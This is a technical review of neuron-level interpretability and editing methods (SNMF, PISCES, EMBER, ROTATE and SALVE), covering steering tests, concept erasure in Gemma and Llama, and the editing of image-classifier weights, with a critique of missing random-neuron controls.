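The second test is the steering test mentioned earlier, in which a model continues the words "I think that". The researchers choose seven target strengths, defined by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. At each strength they try both the feature and its reverse, since some features suppress their concept, and sample eight continuations each way, for a total of 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rates each continuation from 0 to 2 on both how well it expresses the concept and how fluent it is. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low, and the researchers keep each feature's best result over all strengths and signs.

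This test adds a comparison with difference-in-means, a simple supervised method that takes the average MLP output on sentences that express a concept and subtracts the average on sentences that don't. The researchers used 72 sentences of each kind per concept, and applied the method to the concepts that SNMF and the SAEs had found. This comparison did not include GPT-2.

SNMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means. The paper attributes the second result to noise in the difference-in-means average. Sentences about one concept also share other properties, which end up in the average, and tokens in early layers differ so much that their average means little.

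However, the methods SNMF outperformed were weak. Its average score in Llama, out of a maximum of 2, was 0.10 in the first layer, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last layer. The spread between features was about as large as the average, so some features steered reasonably well and many hardly at all. In the first layer, steering often produced the intended concept but made the text incoherent.

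The labels may also have favoured SNMF over difference-in-means. For later layers, GPT-4o-mini wrote each description from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses. SNMF and SAE features were therefore scored against descriptions of their own direct effects, while difference-in-means was scored against descriptions derived from another method's directions.

The contexts that activate a feature most strongly may not show what steering with it does, which is a good reason to describe later features by their outputs. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found SAE features in two small chat models whose strongest contexts were disclaimers about being an AI. Steering with these features could produce a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in the other. They also steered with random directions of matching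 geometry. That control would have been useful here, because picking the best of 14 combinations of strength and sign will find some apparent success even for a meaningless direction.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, described the features and then rated the steered text. Because the same model rated every method, its errors affect the methods' ranking less than their scores.

As with any steering experiment, even a perfect score would be little evidence of what individual neurons contribute. Twenty of a Llama feature's 143 neurons could produce the whole effect while the other 123 merely tend to be active at the same time.

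### The weekday neurons

In a smaller experiment, Shafran and colleagues factorized GPT-2's activity on 200 generated sentences about days, months and other units of time, and obtained a feature for each day of the week. They identified the strongest neurons in each feature and counted how many each pair of features shared. The seven day features shared a core set of neurons that overlapped little with those of randomly chosen other features. The Saturday and Sunday features also shared additional neurons with each other, as did the features for the five working days.

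The counts suggest a division of labour, in which some neurons stand for "a day of the week" and others pick out the day. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified one group of neurons at a time. One group was the core shared by all seven features. The others were each day's exclusive neurons, which appear in that day's feature and in none of the other six. They then measured the change in the logit, or raw next-token score, of each day's name:

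| Amplified neurons | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
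| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |
| Shared core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The core raised each day's logit by between 4.7 and 6.0. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, this multiplies the day's probability by between about 110 and 400 relative to a token whose logit stays the same. It hardly changes which day is most likely, since the increases for any two days differ by at most 1.3.

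The exclusive neurons do change that. Each group raised its own day, by between 0.5 and 4.5, and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions are Thursday's neurons, which raised Wednesday by 0.6, and Saturday's, which raised Sunday by 0.7. Both pairs are neighbouring days, and earlier research had found that GPT-2 represents the days in order around a circle. That may explain the exceptions, but two cases are very little evidence.

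Each group of neurons favoured its own day over the next best by at least 1.7, the margin between Saturday and Sunday for Saturday's neurons. Some groups, however, only weakly promoted their own day. Tuesday's neurons barely raised Tuesday and worked mainly by lowering the other days, by 2.2 to 3.3.

This is better evidence about neurons than the steering test. The shared and exclusive neurons come from the same features, but amplifying each group separately has clearly different effects, as expected from their places in Z. The lists must therefore contain information about what the neurons write.

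This evidence is still about groups of neurons, and it comes from a single prompt. The table covers only the names of days, so the core might also raise the names of months, or many other words. The table also has no row for a random neuron group of the same size, which would show how much any strong intervention affects these tokens.

Amplification also can't establish that the model relies on these neurons. The prompt "I think that" gives no reason to predict a weekday, and the experiment forces one into the output by turning the neurons up, possibly beyond the values they reach on real text. A group can be sufficient to promote a word without being necessary for predicting it. One could test whether GPT-2 uses Tuesday's neurons by removing them on text where "Tuesday" is the right continuation, such as a list of the days in order. GPT-2 might still predict "Tuesday" if another layer or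 an attention head also supplied the answer.

The same problem can arise between features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features that could substitute for one another, so suppressing any one of them left unrelated control tasks intact. Suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the model's output on those tasks to placeholder text. Removing one day's neurons and seeing no change would therefore not show that those neurons play no role.

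### Merging features into broader ones

The shared core suggests that narrow features might combine into broader ones. To look for such combinations, the researchers apply SNMF again to the feature matrix Z, factoring it into a smaller set of features and a new table of nonnegative loadings. They repeat this step to go from 400 features to 200, 100 and 50. A final round of gradient descent adjusts all the levels together so that their product still approximates the original activity. The loadings at each level show which narrow features belong to which broad ones.

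When GPT-2 Small was given sentences about time, features for individual days merged into features for the weekend and for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days in general. This reverses the splitting seen in SAEs, where a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several, as with the three base64 features in the Anthropic model. Shafran and colleagues therefore argue that splitting may reflect how the model reuses groups of neurons, and need not be a by-product of SAE training.

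However, a factorization with fewer features has to merge something, so the tree alone proves little. The researchers therefore tested the features' effects. They generated 873 sentences about the parts and members of 50 everyday things, such as the tires of a car, and factored the activity into 500 features and then 200. They amplified each broad feature and each of its narrow ones separately on 20 prompts. For each narrow feature, they calculated what share of the ten tokens it promoted most was also among the broad feature's top 50.

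That share averaged 46% for 93 broad features in Llama and 37% for 67 broad features in Gemma. When randomly chosen features replaced the true broad ones, it was 5% in Llama and 0% in Gemma. The narrow features under one broad feature had almost no top tokens in common, so the overlap was not simply one effect counted several times.

The relationship between the levels is clearly not random, but part of it results from how the features are computed. The algorithm builds broad features so that their weighted sums reproduce the narrow ones, and output directions are weighted sums of the same neurons' vectors. A broad feature will therefore tend to promote some of the same tokens as the narrow features it helps to rebuild. A stricter test would be to force unrelated narrow features to merge and measure the overlap in promoted tokens. Without that test, it seems plausible but unproven that the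 hierarchy comes from the model and not from the factorization.

### How much depends on the settings

The cut-off p determines how many neurons a feature includes. Shafran and colleagues compared 1% with 5% and 10% in Llama and concluded that 1% was best on both tests. For steering, 1% did have the highest average score in every layer. In layer 23, for example, the average fell from 0.45 at 1% to 0.41 at 5% and 0.34 at 10%. For detection, however, 10% scored slightly higher than 1% in four of the six layers, though these differences are small compared with the variation between features.

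The steering result is useful for tracing because it means the neurons between the top 1% and the top 10% add nothing to a feature's effect and may weaken it. But the researchers didn't test groups smaller than the top 1%, so the smallest sufficient group could have far fewer than 143 neurons.

Different starting points could also produce different lists, because the problem has many local solutions and the algorithm finds only one of them. Three ways of choosing the starting matrices gave similar average scores in Llama, with steering averages in layer 23 between 0.41 and 0.47, but similar scores don't guarantee the same features. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a paper on separating polysemantic channels in image models, classes semi-NMF as unstable across repeated runs. A neuron's membership in a feature would be more convincing if it held across several runs.

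The benchmarks used at most 400 features per layer, while the Anthropic dictionaries had thousands, and the one for Claude 3 Sonnet about a million. More features generally improved detection, but in layer 12 of Gemma they made it worse, possibly because the factorization had more features than the data had concepts. Barez and colleagues, in a survey co-written by Shafran and Geva, call SNMF competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and note that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. A factorization of 200 sentences can only find concepts that appear in them, and a neuron that looks exclusive to Tuesday in those sentences may have other uses in other text. A later method, from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), avoids this dependence on a dataset by decomposing the neurons' weights without recording any activity.

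Tying features to neurons can also bring back the mixed responses that dictionaries were supposed to separate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls each transcoder feature towards a sparse combination of the original MLP's neurons. In one case from Gemma 3 4B, two features of an ordinary transcoder fired only on the word "red", and both were weakly aligned with the same neuron. With the penalty, a single feature took on that neuron's direction and its mixed response to "red" and "transparent". SNMF allows each feature more than a hundred neurons, which should help it avoid this, but shortening the list to make it easier to test could make the feature less specific.

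*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) also used SNMF features to erase concepts from the MLP weights of Llama and Gemma. Afterward, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those concepts was about 44%, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

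## PISCES: finding and editing the neurons that write a concept

SNMF builds its features from limited groups of neurons, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues start from ordinary SAE features and look for the neurons that write them into the residual stream. They built their method, PISCES, for concept erasure, which means editing a model's weights so that it can no longer give correct information about a concept, such as Harry Potter or golf, but keeps the rest of its knowledge. They used a published SAE for the output of each MLP in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

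### Choosing features by their words

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the unembedding matrix, as in the SNMF study, to see which tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. For the concept "Culture of Greece", they picked "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" from the most distinctive words in the Wikipedia article and had a program add similar tokens, such as "Athenian" and "Griechenland". A feature became a candidate if more than four of these tokens were among those it most promoted or suppressed. The researchers then discarded by hand any features that mixed in other subjects, such as one that combined "Greece" with "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians". They also dropped any feature whose removal clearly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

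In Gemma, this left between 4 features (for ancient Rome) and 17 (for guns). None of these steps uses the texts that activate a feature, because the tokens it promotes are usually a better guide to its effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn, however, that promoted tokens are less reliable in early layers.

### The τ rule

The next step goes from features to neurons. As before, e stands for the encoder's weights for one feature and v_i for the output weights of neuron i. The rule is

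m_i = e · v_i

m̂ = the largest m_i of any neuron

select neuron i if m_i ≥ τ m̂

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how many neurons the rule selects. The edit then changes the feature's value inside each selected neuron and rebuilds the neuron's weights with the SAE's decoder:

m_i → −μ m̂

v̄_i = D m̄_i

m̄_i is the neuron's full list of feature values after the change, and μ sets the strength of the edit. If a concept has several features, a neuron needs to pass the test for at least one of them, and the researchers change only the features for which it passed. They edit only the neurons that pass because each rebuilt vector contains a small error and the errors add up.

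Suppose a feature has these scores on four neurons, whose average activity on text about the concept is also known:

| Neuron | Score m_i | Average activity | Amount written | τ = 0.4 (cut-off 0.8) | τ = 0.7 (cut-off 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | selected | selected |
| B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | selected | selected |
| C | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | selected | |
| D | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.50 | | |

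The score leaves out how active each neuron is. Neuron D is so active that it writes almost half of the feature's total of 3.1, but the rule selects it only if τ is 0.25 or lower. The rule selects neuron A at any τ, even though it writes almost nothing. The cut-off is also relative, so the rule selects at least one neuron for every feature, even if all the scores are low.

The rule also misses some neurons because of their sign. Neurons in these models can have negative activity, and one with a score of −2 and an activity of −1 writes as much of the feature as one with a score of 2 and an activity of 1, but only the second can pass the test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues allow for sign when they edit. They run the concept's Wikipedia article through the model, check whether each selected neuron is mostly positive or mostly negative, and reverse the sign of the new value where necessary. A neuron's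 activity affects the procedure only at this step.

PISCES also assumes that an SAE trained on whole MLP outputs can describe the weights of a single neuron. Those outputs are sums of neurons' weight vectors, which supports the scores but gives much weaker support for the rebuilding step. The SAE learned to reconstruct sums over thousands of neurons, and one neuron's weights may look quite different. Anything in them that the SAE fails to represent is removed from the edited neuron along with the concept. Subtracting the feature from the original weights would have avoided this. There are signs of such damage in Gemma, where concepts with more features tended to have lower MMLU scores after the edit (correlation −0.64).

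The strength of the edit, μ, also matters. The researchers tried values from 4 to 50, which do far more than remove the feature. In the example, setting the feature to zero in neurons A, B and C would leave the 1.5 from D, about half of the original total. With μ = 10, each of the three gets a value of −20, and the total falls to −27.5. The edited neurons now write strongly against the concept whenever they fire, which more than cancels what D writes. A strong enough edit can therefore erase a concept even if the list of neurons is badly incomplete.

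### How well the erasure works

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts from each model and asked 50 open-ended questions about each concept. They also tested the edited models on similar domains (for example, *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter) and on MMLU. In a relearning test, they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept, after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. If accuracy recovers anyway, the edit probably hid the knowledge without removing it.

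They compared PISCES with four other methods and tried 100 settings of each method for every concept. RMU fine-tunes the model to disrupt its internal activity on the concept, and ELM trains a small add-on to the weights. MEMIT and AlphaEdit were designed to edit individual facts. The scores are percentages of the unedited model's accuracy:

| Model | Method | Concept | Similar domains | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
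|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
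| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |

Accuracy on the concept was lowest after PISCES in both models, but by less than one point, well within the margin of error. In Gemma, its advantage was that it did less damage elsewhere. In Llama, RMU matched it on everything except relearning, where PISCES was clearly better.

The relearning result is the best evidence that PISCES changes something close to where the model stores the concept, but it isn't conclusive. MEMIT did just as well on this test in Gemma while destroying much of the model's general knowledge, so an edit can resist relearning without being precise. General damage can't explain the PISCES result, but the size of the edit might, because fine-tuning may take longer to undo an edit that strongly suppresses a concept.

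Results also varied a lot between concepts. In Gemma, accuracy fell to 2.7% of its original level for ancient Rome and 3.8% for golf, but only to 37% for uranium and 40% for pornography. All seven features for uranium represented nuclear matters in general. Across the 11 concepts, the better the features matched the concept, the lower the remaining accuracy (a correlation of −0.72). Choosing the right features therefore seems to matter, although 11 concepts is a small sample.

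Suslik and colleagues, two of whom helped develop PISCES, later tested it on eight of these concepts with both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. With settings tuned for open-ended questions, PISCES cut open-ended accuracy from 62% to 14% in Gemma and from 75% to 11% in Llama. Accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions fell much less, from 74% to 67% in Gemma and from 86% to 76% in Llama. Settings tuned for multiple choice lowered it further, to 61% and 52%, but also cut open-ended accuracy on similar domains by about half.

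So the edited models often can't produce an answer that they still recognise. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, the edited Gemma is asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father and answers "Lionel" instead of "Lucius". This is roughly what one would expect from a method that picks features by the words they promote and changes only output weights. The neurons it finds seem to be involved in producing the concept's words, while much of the knowledge appears to be elsewhere.

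### Would other neurons have worked as well?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of how neurons are chosen. PISCES differs from RMU or ELM in almost every respect, including how and how much it changes the weights, so its better scores can't be credited to the τ rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would be to apply the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.

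The control matters because the edit could suppress the concept even when applied to unrelated neurons. Suppose an unrelated neuron E has a score of 0 in the example above and an average activity of 1.0. Setting its feature value to −20 would lower the total by 20, as much as neuron C now does. E would presumably fire on all kinds of text, so the edit would suppress the concept everywhere. But making Harry Potter's vocabulary less likely does little harm in a text about chemistry, so even the tests of general knowledge might not reveal that an unrelated neuron had been edited.

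Varying τ alone could also show roughly how many neurons a concept needs, if accuracy dropped sharply as the first few neurons joined the list and then levelled off. But the researchers tuned τ and μ together, with ten values of each, and kept the best combination for each concept. Editing a few neurons strongly might work as well as editing many weakly, so the selected τ is weak evidence of how many neurons carry a concept.

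Other work on erasure includes controls of this kind. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares several ways of locating knowledge against a random choice of components, and adjusts the cut-offs so that each set has the same number of parameters. *PEAK* (2026), which erases concepts from image generators, replaces its seven selected SAE features with seven random ones and finds that the random ones do not erase nudity. That supports its choice of features, but a similar test for PISCES would not check the choice of neurons.

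Editing randomly chosen neurons may work about as well as editing the ones PISCES selects. *LACUNA* (2026) cites earlier work which found that successful unlearning does not depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods select. It adds that comparing localization methods with one another can't settle the matter, because this measures only whether they agree. It therefore provides a testbed in which researchers know which parameters hold the knowledge. A version of the τ rule could be tested similarly, by checking whether its highest-scoring neurons are the ones that hold a planted fact.

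### Erasing a concept from the embeddings too

Suslik and colleagues suspected that methods like PISCES leave some knowledge in the model because they edit only the MLPs. So they added EMBER, a second edit that changes the token embeddings.

For the MLPs, they used SNMF on 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. They kept features whose average loading was at least about twice as high on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the neutral ones, and asked a language model to check that the features matched the concept. To shorten each feature's list of neurons further, they added up each neuron's share of all the concept's features in a layer and kept the smallest group of neurons that held 95% of the total. This group made up less than 3% of the neurons in Gemma and less than 5% in Llama.

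Their edit removes a feature's direction from the selected neurons' weights. If f is the direction that the feature writes into the residual stream, scaled to length 1, each neuron's output weights change by

v_j → v_j − δ (v_j · f) f

A δ of 1 removes the direction exactly, and a larger δ reverses it. The input weights, which determine when a neuron fires, can be changed in a similar way. Changing only the input weights generally erased more than changing only the output weights. This suggests that PISCES, which leaves the input weights alone, misses a more effective place to intervene.

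For the embeddings, they use a related factorization that writes each token's embedding as a sum of features plus an error:

e_t = Σ Y_it z_i + ε_t

They then subtract the concept's features from the embeddings of tokens that appear only in the concept sentences:

e_t → e_t − δ Σ Y_it z_i (summing over the concept's features only)

Unlike the PISCES edit, this edit leaves the error ε_t in place, so the token keeps whatever the factorization did not capture. It changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for any concept. After the researchers erased Harry Potter with both edits, Gemma could still answer a question about Prince Harry, although "Harry" was one of the edited tokens.

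Across 18 concepts, the MLP edit alone lowered multiple-choice accuracy to about 44%, from 73% in Gemma and 84% in Llama. Adding the embedding edit lowered it further, to 38% in Gemma and 29% in Llama. After relearning, accuracy in Llama was 35%, compared with 70% for RMU and 76% for CRISP, a method that fine-tunes a model to suppress SAE features. Tracing a concept to a perfect list of MLP neurons may therefore still miss some of what the model holds about it.

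To test whether choosing the right tokens was enough, Suslik and colleagues also changed the same tokens' embeddings in two other ways. They added random noise scaled to the size of their own edit on each token, or replaced each embedding with the average over the whole vocabulary. Without any MLP edit, EMBER reduced multiple-choice accuracy in Llama to 46%, compared with 77% for the noise and 70% for the average, so the direction of the edit matters too. The PISCES paper lacks a test that keeps the direction fixed and varies the neurons, and Suslik and colleagues don't report a comparison with random neurons for their MLP edit either.

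Replacing a token's embedding with the average erased less than EMBER did, which is a little surprising because the replacement removes everything specific to that token, including anything about the concept. EMBER can hardly have removed more of the concept than that, so its extra effect probably comes from over-subtraction. The researchers tried δ up to 200, and the erasure kept improving rapidly until δ was around 50. As with PISCES, the edited weights seem to work against the concept and not merely to lack it.

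### Splitting one neuron's weights

A neuron that writes a concept may also write several others. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* introduces ROTATE, a method that splits one neuron's weights into directions that each stand for a recognisable group of words. The paper calls these directions "vocabulary channels", but they are parts of one neuron, not channels in the sense of a layer's separate coordinates.

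The method relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from all the others. Multiplying a neuron's weights by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, and a neuron that writes a single concept should have very high scores for a small group of tokens and low scores for the rest. Evidence for this comes from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, where neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts typically had higher kurtosis than at least 90% of random neurons in the same layers.

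ROTATE takes a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a rotated version v that minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favours directions that single out a few tokens, and the rest of the formula keeps v close to the original weights. After finding a direction, the algorithm ignores the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Different random starts produced very similar directions in a test on 50 neurons.

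For example, one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma has a positive activation on text about negation and polarity, such as comparisons in computer code, and a negative activation on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Its output weights contain one direction for words such as "negative" and "positive", and others for "wasn't", "until" and "wait". When the activation is negative, the sign of everything the neuron writes flips, and it promotes the second group. A single score from the τ rule would not show this arrangement.

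To test whether the directions are separate, the researchers removed one from a neuron's output weights and checked which words the remaining vector expressed. They scaled the vector up and inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat words, then counted the words the model produced. Removing a direction made its top 50 tokens 87% to 90% less frequent on average. The tokens of other directions in the same neuron became 14% to 24% more frequent.

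The first figure is impressive but not very surprising, because the test measures changes in the same tokens that define the removed direction. The second is an average with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points, so removing one direction must often have changed another's tokens considerably. In normal use, prompts never contain a neuron's weights, so the experiment shows what the weight vector contains but not how much the neuron affects ordinary predictions.

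To test the input side on real text, the researchers took the 1,000 passages that most activated each neuron and found the direction that best matched each passage. Removing that direction from the weights reduced the neuron's activity almost to zero, while removing a different one left it nearly unchanged. This is stronger evidence, although the design partly favours this result, since the best-matching direction is by definition most aligned with the passage.

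For 20 neurons in Gemma, 97% of the directions' top tokens were outside the top 200 for the neuron's undivided input weights. Their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to that of a random token. The paper takes this as a sign that ROTATE finds information hidden in the undivided weights. But it could also mean that the directions largely cancel one another on those tokens, in which case some directions may reflect the decomposition more than the neuron.

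The study also provides an indirect check on PISCES, because it uses SAE features to split the same neurons. For each feature or direction, a language model wrote sentences that fitted its description and others that did not, and the researchers tested whether the fitting ones activated the neuron more. In the fairest comparison, which used the same procedure to describe SAE features and ROTATE's directions, 34% to 49% of SAE features passed, compared with 46% to 71% of ROTATE's directions and 17% to 25% of random ones. SAE features therefore carry some information about individual neurons, but more than half of those that looked most prominent in a neuron's weights failed to predict what activates it. The SAEs came from the residual stream and the weights from the neurons' input side, so the failure rate for PISCES could differ.

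## SALVE: editing an image classifier through decoder weights

Flovik's method, SALVE, permanently edits the weights of an image classifier, using a feature's decoder weights to decide how much to change each classifier weight. The last layer of an image classifier feeds directly into the class scores, whereas a neuron in a language model often affects the next token only through several later layers.

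Flovik fine-tuned two networks on Imagenette, which has ten classes, after they had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In ResNet-18, the SAE learns from the 512 channels of the last pooled layer. The other network, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Its classifier takes as input the final vector of one extra token that stands for the whole image, and the SAE learns from that vector's 768 coordinates. These belong to the residual stream, so they are less natural units than ResNet-18's filters.

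### From a class to a weight edit

To choose a feature for a class, Flovik averages each feature's loading over the class's images and picks the feature whose average is furthest from zero. The encoder has no ReLU, so loadings can be negative. A feature that rarely fires, or whose loading changes sign from image to image, has a small average.

The edit then uses that feature's decoder weight c_j for each channel j. If w_ij is the classifier's weight from channel j to class i, the new weight is

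w′_ij = w_ij × max(0, 1 ± α|c_j|)

The minus sign suppresses the feature, the plus sign enhances it, and α sets the strength. Taking the maximum stops a weight from changing sign.

The formula scales each channel's weights to every class by the same factor, which has the same effect on the scores as scaling the channel itself. Suppression is therefore a partial zero ablation that reduces channels with larger decoder weights more. Channel j is fully ablated once α|c_j| reaches 1.

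Suppose a church feature has decoder weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 on three channels, and α is 1:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Church score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder weight | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Channel value | 2 | 1 | 2 | |
| Weight to "church" | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | |
| Contribution before the edit | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Multiplier | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| Contribution after the edit | 1.5 | 0.7 | −1.8 | 0.4 |

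Channel 1's weight falls from 1.5 to 0.75, which halves its contribution. If the same channels have weights of −0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 to "golf ball", that score rises from 1.3 to 1.47, and the prediction changes from church to golf ball.

### The critical suppression threshold

Flovik also wanted to measure how strongly a class relies on its main feature. The critical suppression threshold, α_crit, is the smallest α at which the class's score reaches zero on a given image, leaving out the constant bias term. With x_j for the value of channel j, the score after suppression is

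z(α) = Σ w_ij x_j max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

As long as no multiplier has reached zero, this is a straight line:

z(α) = z − αR, where R = Σ |c_j| w_ij x_j

Here z is the original score without the bias. Setting z(α) to zero gives the linear estimate

α_crit ≈ z / R

In the example, R is 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.6, so the threshold is 2.0/1.6 = 1.25. This is exact because channel 1's multiplier is the first to reach zero, and it does so only at α = 2. The ratio R/z is an average of the |c_j|, weighted by each channel's contribution, so the threshold is low when most of the score comes through channels with large decoder weights.

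The estimate fails when the required α is so large that some multipliers have already reached zero. Suppose channel 3 has a value of only 0.2 on another image. The score is then 3.8 and R is 1.78, so the estimate is 2.13. But channel 1's multiplier reaches zero at α = 2, so the score falls more slowly after that and reaches zero only at α = 2.86.

Flovik describes the estimate as a lower bound, which is true in this example because the channel that reached zero supported the class. If the channels that reach zero mostly count against the class, the estimate can be too high.

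Flovik also finds the threshold without the approximation, by trying a range of α values and interpolating. The linear condition held for most images in ResNet-18 but failed for most in ViT-B/16, where the estimate was much too low. Flovik suggests that the transformer's curved representation space may be partly responsible. However, both calculations start from the same final vector and classifier weights, so the gap between them must result directly from multipliers that have reached zero.

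The classifier also picks whichever class scores highest, so a score of zero has no special significance for the prediction. In the example, "golf ball" overtakes "church" at an α of about 0.4, far below the threshold of 1.25. Flovik compared the thresholds with the α at which accuracy on a class fell to 50%. The two agreed well in ResNet-18, but in ViT-B/16 the predictions typically changed well before the score reached zero.

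Comparing thresholds between classes is harder. Doubling all of a feature's decoder weights would halve its threshold without changing the classifier, and features can differ in scale this way because Flovik's training code does not fix each feature's length at 1. A class with a low threshold might rely heavily on its feature, or the feature might just have large decoder weights.

### Churches and golf balls

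Suppressing the church feature in ResNet-18 reduced accuracy on churches to near zero, with little effect on the other nine classes. Flovik got similar results when suppressing features for the other classes, and for churches in ViT-B/16. Enhancing the golf-ball feature left accuracy on golf balls nearly perfect, but since there was hardly any room for improvement, this is evidence only that the edit does no harm.

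Flovik also tried both edits on a photograph, taken from outside the dataset, of a church and a golf ball. The unedited network classified it as a church. Either suppressing the church feature or enhancing the golf-ball feature changed the classification to golf ball.

Ten SAEs with different random starting points learned different features, but Flovik got nearly identical results when suppressing the main church feature in each at increasing strengths. Accuracy on churches held steady and then dropped sharply, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one SAE. Flovik does not compare the ten sets of decoder weights, so it is unclear whether the SAEs picked out the same channels each time or whether quite different weightings work equally well.

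The batch size used to fine-tune the classifier mattered more. With batches of 8 to 16 images, a moderate α could suppress every class. With batches of 64 to 128, only some classes could be brought close to zero, and in some experiments accuracy partly recovered as α increased further. The main experiments used batches of 16, which is at the favourable end of this range. Flovik suspects that large batches lead to more entangled representations, but did not test this directly.

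### A feature shared by churches and petrol pumps

One ResNet-18 feature responds to tower-like shapes, and the images that activate it most include churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, while enhancing it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. According to Flovik, the network relies on this feature to recognise some older, column-shaped pumps, but it can also recognise churches by their steeples or stained glass.

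This explanation is plausible. A feature can be strongly active on a class without being necessary for recognizing it. One could test the explanation directly by suppressing the tower feature together with the other church features and checking whether accuracy on churches falls.

As a small side effect, suppressing the tower feature raised accuracy on chain saws and enhancing the feature lowered it. Flovik concludes that the network has learned a spurious negative correlation, so that the tower feature inhibits the chain-saw class.

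A simpler possible explanation is that the network sometimes mistakes chain saws for petrol pumps. Lowering the petrol-pump score would then correct some of those mistakes, even if the tower feature has no effect on the chain-saw score. Polysemantic channels could also be responsible, because the edit scales everything a channel carries, not just the part due to towers. Measuring the chain-saw score before and after the edit would help distinguish these explanations.

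### More classes, more overlap

CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, is a harder test. Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18 on it to about 80% accuracy and trained an SAE with the same settings as before. More features were shared between classes this time, including one that was strongly active on babies, boys and girls. Flovik therefore edited a feature that belonged mainly to a single class, aquarium fish.

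Suppressing this feature lowered accuracy on aquarium fish. Off-target effects were limited at moderate strengths but grew at higher ones. Steering with the same feature gave a very similar pattern, which Flovik takes as a sign that the limiting factor was the SAE's features rather than the editing method. That may be right, but the classes could also share channels in the classifier itself, and then a better SAE would help less. Results from one hand-picked class are also weak evidence about the other 99, especially those without a dominant feature of their own.

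### Other ways to suppress a class

Flovik compared SALVE with two other methods on the church task in Imagenette. The first was steering with the same church feature. The second was a version of ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. This version changes the classifier's weights so that the church score on a single representative church image becomes strongly negative, for example −10. Each weight changes in proportion to its channel's value on that image, so the method needs no dictionary. Like SALVE, both methods reduced accuracy on churches to near zero with little damage to other classes.

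SALVE has practical advantages over these methods. Unlike steering, it adds no computation when the network runs, and it provides a threshold for each image. But the comparison gives no reason to think that decoder weights identify the right channels better than the alternatives do.

Suppressing a class does not require choosing channels. In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtracted a constant from one class's bias in ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell from 93.2% to zero, while accuracy on the others rose from 95.5% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the chosen class fell from 76% to zero and barely changed on the others. Zheng and colleagues attribute the small gains to fewer images being misclassified as the suppressed class, which could also explain the chain saws.

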